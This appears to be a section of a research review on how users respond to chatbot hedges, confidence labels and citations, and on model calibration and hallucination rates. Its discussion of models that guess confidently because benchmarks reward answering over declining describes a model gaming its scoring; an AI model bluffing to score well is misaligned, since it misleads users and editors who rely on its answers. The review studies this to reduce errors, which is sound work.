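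Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at recognising doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer might be wrong but didn't know the right one. A student with the same doubt and the county history in front of her could look it up.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of ignorance, because none gave the relevant knowledge to some participants and withheld it from others. Steyvers and colleagues came closest by comparing people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it below 50%. With GPT-3.5, the first group scored 0.600 on discrimination and the second scored 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance. Their calibration errors were almost identical. People often misjudge what they know, though, and few of the participants were experts, so the comparison is weak evidence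 about a journal referee working in her own field.

### Length and conversational style

In the second round of their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while replies that only stated a level of certainty had about nine. People had the least confidence in the bare statements of certainty, more in the short explanations, and the most in the long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

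The researchers conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. This is plausible, but longer explanations also give more reasons, and people may have been responding to those. Padding explanations with sentences that add no reasons would test whether length alone raises confidence. Either way, a student who asks a chatbot to explain its answer may become more certain of a wrong date without getting any better at spotting the error.

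Studies of which answers people prefer show a similar pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that a difference in length was associated with a 21.4% difference in how often human judges chose an answer to a research question. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that users preferred longer answers, though the kind of news outlet an answer cited made no significant difference. Preferring an answer doesn't necessarily mean believing it, and a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked.

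These preferences still matter because developers train models on them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training may be one reason models write explanations that sound surer than the models' own probabilities justify. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, much as people justify to themselves a choice they have already made.

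There is less direct evidence about conversational style. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy make a chatbot seem more competent and trustworthy. It also describes "expert mimicry", in which citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing make text look authoritative. Ordinary chatbot answers combine several of these features, so comparing a chatbot's answer with a web page wouldn't show which feature persuades people.

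### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either search results for the answer's text or random links taken from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjusting for differences among participants, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

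Trust ratings were only 0.13 points higher for answers with random citations than for answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Their analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

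Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. Doing so only displayed the web address, so they must have opened and read the cited page even less often. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, since people who already had doubts were presumably more likely to check.

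A much larger experiment gives stronger evidence that weak sources can reassure people. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust very slightly, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The answers' wording stayed the same, so tone and length can't explain the increase.

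Trust was no lower when some of the references were broken, irrelevant or invented. However, the researchers had replaced only one reference in each of seven answers. The other two answers already contained hallucinated references from Google. People couldn't notice a bad link unless they clicked on it. The result therefore shows that people seldom inspect references, but it doesn't show that they would accept a bad one after seeing it.

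*Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI search answers users preferred. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant ones helped almost as much (0.27). Some irrelevant citations pointed to real sources on a related subject, or came with claims that differed slightly from the source. Wiki Education's staff found this fault, called failed verification, in most of the student articles they checked.

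Other users seem to be more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, people clearly preferred relevant citations that were correctly attached to claims, and length mattered less to them than to Search Arena's users. Perhaps they know the literature better. The judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* preferred fewer citations from more varied sources, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot that mismatch without opening any sources, but have to open the cited source to detect failed verification.

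### Distrust of AI answers

A chatbot's tone would matter less if people were wary of anything it wrote. Li and Aral tested for this wariness by telling some participants that an answer came from AI and others that the same text did not. The second group trusted the answer 0.04 points more and were 0.14 points more willing to share it.

The difference in sharing remained statistically significant under a stricter test, but the difference in trust did not. The second group also saw the text in the layout of an ordinary Google search result, which may explain some of the effect. Whatever the cause, a difference of 0.04 points on a seven-point scale is unlikely to stop people from copying a date.

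There is little evidence that people are especially cautious about AI answers on medicine. Participants were less willing to share an answer about how often adults need vaccines when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they did not trust it significantly less. The same was true of the answer on climate change, while the label lowered both trust and willingness to share for the answer on inflation. People may be warier of AI on serious subjects in general, but one question about vaccines can't establish much about health.

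People who often used AI trusted its answers more than those who rarely or never did. So a good-faith user who goes to a chatbot for help with an article is probably less suspicious of its answers than the average adult in this experiment.

### Real conversations

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the two can differ, since people may rely on an answer to save time even if they doubt it. Conversation logs can show part of how people rely on answers.

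Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations dated from 2023 to 2025, and users had either shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

Among those answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, with words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% gave a web address. A person who reviewed a small sample judged that about a third of the answers counted as appealing to authority did not, which would lower the first figure to roughly 21%. The 1.33% probably understates how often users saw a link, because the released data don't preserve every link that appeared on screen. Even so, answers that appealed to an authority were far more common than answers with a source the reader could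 open.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. A language model classified the replies. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those the model labelled as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

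An answer's wording only weakly predicted what the user did next. Users were 10% more likely to check an answer, relative to simply carrying on, when it expressed uncertainty. If they normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 100 when the answers expressed uncertainty. Emphatically confident wording had no clear association with checking, but users were 8% more likely to challenge answers worded that way.

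This is some evidence against the idea that a confident tone discourages people from checking, but it doesn't refute it. Biswas and Lin did not assign the wording at random, and chatbots may use emphatic phrases in arguments that are already under way. The study's software also looked for strong assertions of certainty, so it would have counted a flat statement such as "The bridge opened in 1874" as having no confident wording, even though people in the laboratory relied most on flat statements.

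The task seemed to matter more than the wording. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, while a student who has asked for a paragraph about a bridge gets no such signal.

The logs also leave out much of the behaviour that matters for published errors. If the student checks the date in a library and finds it is right, her next message will probably count as accepting the answer. If she copies the date and closes the window, there is no next message, so Biswas and Lin's sample excludes that answer. They didn't test whether the answers were true, so the 28.7% includes mistaken challenges to correct answers, and the rest includes many answers that users were right to accept.

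Checking an answer inside the chat doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, which would have counted as checking. He also searched for the case elsewhere and couldn't find it. That was a much better check, but it would not have appeared in the chat log.

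## Uncertainty shown to users: experiments with hedges, labels and sources

The chat logs could not show whether hedges cause people to check an answer. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which answers carry a sign of doubt. Their experiments measure what people believe about an answer, whether they adopt it and whether they open its sources. Like the other laboratory evidence, these experiments do not follow answers through to publication.

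### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few non-experts could answer. Everyone could search the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

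With first-person hedges, people gave the AI's answer 74.8% of the time, down from 80.9% with plain answers, and their own accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be chance. An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones:

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
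| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI (gave the same answer anyway) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Hedges reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with an explicit warning. People without the AI did better, largely because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw plain answers. Hedges prompted some extra searching, but far less than having no AI answer did. In the group that saw hedges written in the first person, people reported searching for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of those with unhedged ones.

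It is uncertain whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two directly. A hedge changed people's responses to that particular answer more in the impersonal group than in the first-person group. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, and those participants were less willing to use it again. That wariness is useful if the system is wrong half the time, as this one was, but less so if it is nearly always right.

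Wording had much larger effects in other experiments. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". In the medical experiment, an explanation and links followed the hedge, which probably weakened its effect. Chatbots usually give students explanations too, so the medical experiment is the better guide to how students behave.

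### Confidence labels

A developer can also put the doubt beside the answer instead of in its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in one of six displays:

- no indicator;
- a line of text giving high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent bubble;
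- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons showing sources;
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant", or a more doubtful one.

The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. One included advice to water the plant every day, another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing force by mass, and the third gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

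On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 on average and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence label and the answer's actual correctness each changed ratings by only about 0.15 points.

The differences between displays were even smaller, with average ratings from 3.66 for the bubble to 3.79 for source icons. No pair differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But these averages are a poor test of confidence labels because they combine high and low labels, which push ratings in opposite directions.

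The researchers also gave high and low labels to right and wrong answers alike. This lets them measure how people respond to a label, but a chatbot whose labels told users nothing about accuracy could hardly have helped anyone spot errors. The results do allow a rough estimate of what accurate labels would achieve. A label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so its effect can simply be added to that of correctness. If every right answer had a high label and every wrong one a low label, the gap in perceived accuracy would be:

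(3.77 − 3.62) + (3.77 − 3.62) = 0.30

That is twice the gap with random labels, but still less than a third of a point. The estimate assumes perfect labels, which no model can supply, and this pushes it up. It may be too low in another respect, because people who saw a single screenshot couldn't learn that the labels were reliable. Someone who had seen a chatbot's low-confidence answers turn out wrong for a month would probably take the next low-confidence label more seriously.

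Readers rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence labels also worked less well on medical answers, but the labels' effect on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The medical answers included advice to consult a professional, which may have lowered their ratings regardless of the label.

After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones, while the differences between displays disappeared. Errors labelled as high-confidence reduced trust the most, partly because the label had raised it beforehand. This loss of trust gives developers a commercial reason not to overstate confidence, but it does little to protect an encyclopedia, since a student who copies a wrong date may never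 learn that it was wrong.

### What people think "85% confident" means

Before running the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence would mean. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

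Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph about a covered bridge that contains 20 claims, and labels it "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the whole paragraph is right, it most likely contains no errors. If it is the share of claims that are right, three of the 20 are wrong. If it is the share of claims that come from the cited county history, the label measures only sourcing, and the claims could all be true or all be false. Even if the percentage is accurate, a user who thinks the software has already checked the claims won't look anything up.

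Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, percentages produced significantly less initial trust than plain "high" and "low" labels. The lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since half of the answers were wrong, but the mismatch means that people's preferences are a poor guide to how a display will affect them.

A sample of eight young Americans is too small and narrow to establish how common each interpretation is. But their differing interpretations show that a developer could calibrate a model well and still mislead its users by not explaining what its confidence number means.

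### Highlighting doubtful words

Unlike a single score for a whole paragraph, highlighting the words to which the model gave a low probability could show a student which dates to look up.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested it on reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and on guesses at how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The 400 participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of the advice was good and some was bad. The results cover the cases in which the advice conflicted with the participant's first answer:

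| Task and display | Took good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| LSAT, doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Jar, plain advice | 47% | 68% |
| Jar, doubtful words highlighted | 30% | 77% |

For the jars, taking advice means moving almost all the way to the AI's number. With highlighting, people rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Only the rise from 44% to 62% and the fall from 47% to 30% were statistically significant.

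Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it contradicts a user 100 times and is right in 90 of them. At the LSAT rates, highlighting would lead the user to reject about 13 more correct answers and about two more wrong ones:

90 × (0.66 − 0.52) = 12.6

10 × (0.62 − 0.44) = 1.8

With highlighting, the user loses seven correct answers for every error she avoids. If the AI were right only half the time, highlighting would do slightly more good than harm, with nine errors avoided for seven correct answers lost. These figures assume that people react the same way to a better model, and the 14-point fall they are based on could be due to chance.

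The harm from rejecting good advice also depends on what happens next. The participants couldn't look up the answer, so rejecting good advice usually left them with a worse answer. A student who distrusts a correct date can confirm it at the library, which takes her an afternoon but adds no error to the encyclopedia. If she leaves the date out, readers lose a fact, but most editors would probably prefer a missing date to a wrong one. A lawyer who discards a real and helpful precedent may seriously harm his client.

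A fixed reminder to verify the advice worked better on the LSAT questions than highlighting. People took slightly more of the good advice (71%) and rejected more of the bad (56%), and there was a significant improvement in the ratio Bo and colleagues used to combine the two. The reminder produced no such improvement with the jars. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a message that never changes.

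A later experiment found that highlighting had the opposite effect. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions much like those Kim and colleagues had used. The uncertainty scores came from the model itself instead of being assigned at random. People who saw individual words shaded by uncertainty agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no scores, but they were no more accurate.

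Several differences could explain the conflict. The LSAT participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while most people who face a hard medical question have no answer to defend. Light shading may also reassure readers about the unshaded words. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an older small model, and the researchers deliberately left them unadjusted, although such scores are often overconfident about wrong answers.

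Villavicencio and colleagues also tested a diagram that split the answer into steps and gave each one a score. It didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. People opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They may have felt that the answer had already been checked. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly took high confidence to mean that someone had verified the answer.

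### Sources and contradictions

Sources offer readers something to check for themselves. In an experiment from some of the same researchers as the hedging study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither:

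| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers were often more convincing. Adding sources to a bare answer made people more likely to accept it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. This benefit was smaller when the answer also had an explanation, as a chatbot's answer usually does. Hedges and highlighting mostly made people more cautious about both right and wrong answers.

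Sources mainly helped the people who opened them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who clicked on a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect more careful people clicking more.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find a statement that contradicted the chatbot. Failed verification, where the cited source leaves out the claim, is harder to notice because the source doesn't contradict it.

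Three of the explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three such explanations and they concerned different questions from the rest. But a contradiction within one paragraph is about as clear a warning as a reader could get without opening a source, and participants still gave the chatbot's answer most of the time.

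### What people say they do

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. When asked what motivated them to double-check AI information, 52.2% chose making sure it was accurate before sharing it with others. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did.

The experiments suggest that people check sources less than they say they do. In the study of sources and explanations, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, although each had four answers with links. Kim and colleagues found that participants with AI answers opened a link for about a third of the questions but reported using their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the link's title. One wrote that if the title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer".

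Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Is That Clear?*. Of their 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. In a pilot with 21 other people, only one spotted a planted factual error, although the source contradicting it was available. In the main experiment, people who first answered the chatbot's questions about their preferences spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Feeling understood by a chatbot may reduce checking, whether or not the answer expresses confidence.

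The 52.2% may still have been telling the truth. They gave a reason for checking, not how often they checked, and people may take more care over something they mean to share than over a researcher's trivia question. An experiment can't test that if its participants have nobody to share the answer with.

Some studies measure decisions such as whether to share or publish an AI-generated response, which are closer to the decision that leads to published errors. Warren and colleagues cite their own 2026 fact-checking experiment as an example. Li and Aral asked people how willing they were to share an AI answer with a friend. Choosing to share an answer in a study is still different from adding it to an encyclopedia under one's own name.

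A more direct test would have people write short encyclopedia entries with a chatbot that hedged accurately, hedged at random or never hedged. Researchers could then count the false statements in the entries, the chatbot's correct statements that writers left out, and the hedges that writers kept.

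## Uncertainty from the model: would calibration reduce the spread?

In several of the experiments with hedges and labels, the researchers chose which answers carried a warning. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to produce its own warnings, and they help only if they fall mostly on its wrong answers. The evidence on whether models can do this comes mainly from technical tests, which don't measure what users believe or publish, though a few studies of rewritten text suggest what happens to hedges before publication.

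### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of how far a model falls short of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculate it by sorting answers into bins according to confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

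Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ⱼ is the number in bin *j*, and the last two terms are the share of right answers in that bin and its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and gets 80% of those right. It gives 60% to the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.05:

0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

A model with a perfect ECE of zero can still be no help to an editor. In an invented example, two models each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and an editor has time to check 200:

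| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% for all 1,000 claims | 98% for 800 claims, 58% for 200 |
| Wrong claims | 100 | 16 of the 800, 84 of the 200 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Errors left after 200 checks | about 80 | 16 |

Model A gives the editor no reason to check one claim before another, so she picks at random and finds about 20 errors. With Model B, she checks the 200 doubtful claims and finds 84. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, and count a tie in confidence between a right claim and a wrong one as half.

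*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published tests and finds that discrimination on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. Model B is slightly above that range. If a calibrated model with two confidence levels scored 0.71, its 200 doubtful claims would include only about 58 of the 100 errors. The editor would leave the other 42, which is still about half as many as with Model A. Some of the tests used models as old as GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

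A model could also withhold its doubtful answers, but a model with poor discrimination, meaning it can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, would withhold many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had a discrimination of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. An encyclopedia might accept losing half of the right answers, but a company selling a general-purpose chatbot would probably refuse.

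Improving calibration can make discrimination worse. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of converting a model's raw scores into probabilities, and the one that gave the lowest ECE was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A developer who optimised only for calibration could end up with something closer to Model A.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is enough to produce errors even if the training text contains none. The clearest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the error rate after this stage should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20%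 wrong. The opening date of a minor covered bridge is the same sort of fact.

Calibration doesn't prevent these errors. The proof shows that a model that never erred after this stage would have to be badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated model gives some probability to plausible but wrong dates. However, the proof concerns the probability of producing a piece of text, not the confidence a chatbot expresses to a user. A developer can still train the model afterwards to answer "I don't know".

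Kalai and colleagues think the tests that developers use to compare models discourage answering "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave only partial credit. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it leaves the other 40 unanswered, but if it guesses, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 errors.

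A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the examiner sets that fraction equal to *t* and solves for *L*:

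*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 28 and the one that declines still scores 60. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high.

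Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then tested how the scoring affects a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers a question twice and compares its two answers. If they disagree, it declines. They tried this on 4,326 short factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, by subtracting the score with a one-point penalty from the accuracy:

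| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the method | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With GPT-5, the method removed about four wrong answers for every right one it lost. Most editors would welcome that, but a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the method than without it.

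The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but still too few. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra method, so they would have done better by declining every question. *I-CALM* (2026) takes a similar approach, adding instructions about humility and truthfulness to the stated payoffs without retraining the model.

#### Objections to the scoring account

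Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be. A student who asks when a bridge opened doesn't add that she needs 90% confidence because the date is going into an encyclopedia. Their scheme also has only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined), so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1874". And it marks a long answer wrong whether it contains one false claim or many, although an editor would much rather fix one sentence than 40.

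Another objection is that web search solves the problem, since a model can look up what it didn't learn in training. Kalai and colleagues reply that the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

The evidence that scoring causes the guessing is also indirect. The 2026 experiment shows that different scoring would favour a more careful model, but not that developers would then build one. Developers may have commercial reasons to prefer decisive answers, because users seem to like them. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declines many questions, even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than the company's earlier o4-mini. The earlier model got more than three quarters of the same questions wrong.

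Yona and colleagues argue that if a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a penalty can only make it decline more of both. Some researchers believe that models contain a usable signal of truth and that better methods will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact, since the methods tried so far work poorly on new kinds of question. The table above is somewhat encouraging, because comparing two answers removed far more errors than right answers, but even GPT-5 with this method was still wrong on 14% of the questions.

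At least one prominent leaderboard has changed its incentives. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on a test of factual recall counts for 10% of a model's overall score and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. The second part is calculated only over the questions that the model doesn't get right. For a model that gets half of the questions right and almost never guesses, one more guess pays off only if its chance of being right is above 50%:

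10 × *p* = 5 × 2 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.5

Another test of knowledge and reasoning, which also counts for 10%, still gives credit only for right answers.

### How often models guessed in late 2026

The recall test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't have the answer:

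| Model | Effort setting | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | November | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | October | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | December | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | high | December | 4% |

The October and November figures come from the company's articles on Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. The wide range among leading models suggests that frequent guessing results partly from how developers train them and is not a fixed limit of the technology.

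A high hallucination rate is not the same as a high error rate. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, had the highest accuracy in December, 79%. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right:

12 / 21 ≈ 57%

A model with a 4% hallucination rate that answered half the questions correctly would get only 2% wrong but decline 48%. A student using Fable instead would get more correct dates, but also six times as many false ones.

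The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration. A wrong answer would presumably still count as wrong even if it began with a well-judged hedge. The rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly, either. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is unlikely to be a better source of facts than the largest models.

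### Whether a model's wording matches its confidence

Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty, a more modest goal than eliminating errors. A model should sound sure when it would give the same answer if asked again, and doubtful when it might well give a different one. This is easier to achieve than accuracy because the model's wording has to match only its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Some errors will therefore still be stated confidently, since a faithful model that consistently answers 1874 won't hedge even if the date is wrong.

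Models don't seem to learn to match their wording to their internal uncertainty just by predicting text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) trained a Classical Chinese model from scratch, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. An internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but the model never expressed it in words.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of ways to measure a model's confidence. The researchers gave 23 versions of openly available models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, the agreement among ten repeated answers, the confidence it stated as a percentage and the hedge it wrote. To turn hedges into numbers, they asked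 up to ten people per language what range of confidence each phrase conveyed.

The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, with stated percentages the worst. Some models even gave less than 25% confidence to their own choice out of four options, even though the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

Without answer options, as in most real conversations, every confidence measure the researchers tried was poorly calibrated. The ECE was 0.49 for hedges, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about half the scale on average, and 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer. The study tested small and medium-sized models, and the larger ones were better calibrated, so these figures are weak evidence about a model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

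Readers add further imprecision. English speakers gave an average range of 23 percentage points for a single phrase. Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high certainty than speakers of other languages did. Ordinary words could probably still convey the difference between Model B's 98% and 58%, but not between 70% and 80%.

Developers could train models to hedge more faithfully, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed training example that answers "I don't know" becomes misleading if the model has since learned the fact. A model might also learn a shortcut from such examples, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. It would then hedge about an obscure bridge whether or not it had the right date.

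### Confidence in each claim of a long text

An editor needs a separate confidence for each claim in an article, to see which claims are more likely to be wrong than others. A model can score well overall by giving high confidence to easy articles and low confidence to hard ones, yet be unable to pick out the wrong sentences in either.

Amit and colleagues tested for this with more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used long tasks with a single correct result, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence, so software could mark every small unit right or wrong. Within a single answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.70 on discrimination, where 0.50 is guessing. Discrimination was better for whole lines than for single entries.

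Reasoning training and step-by-step prompts raised the share of correct units by 78% in relative terms but reduced discrimination, the model's ability to rank its own output, by 23%. Calibration also improved, but the researchers found that higher accuracy explained the improvement. This may reconcile their result with Yona and colleagues' remark that reasoning models express confidence better, since a model can become better calibrated while discriminating less well.

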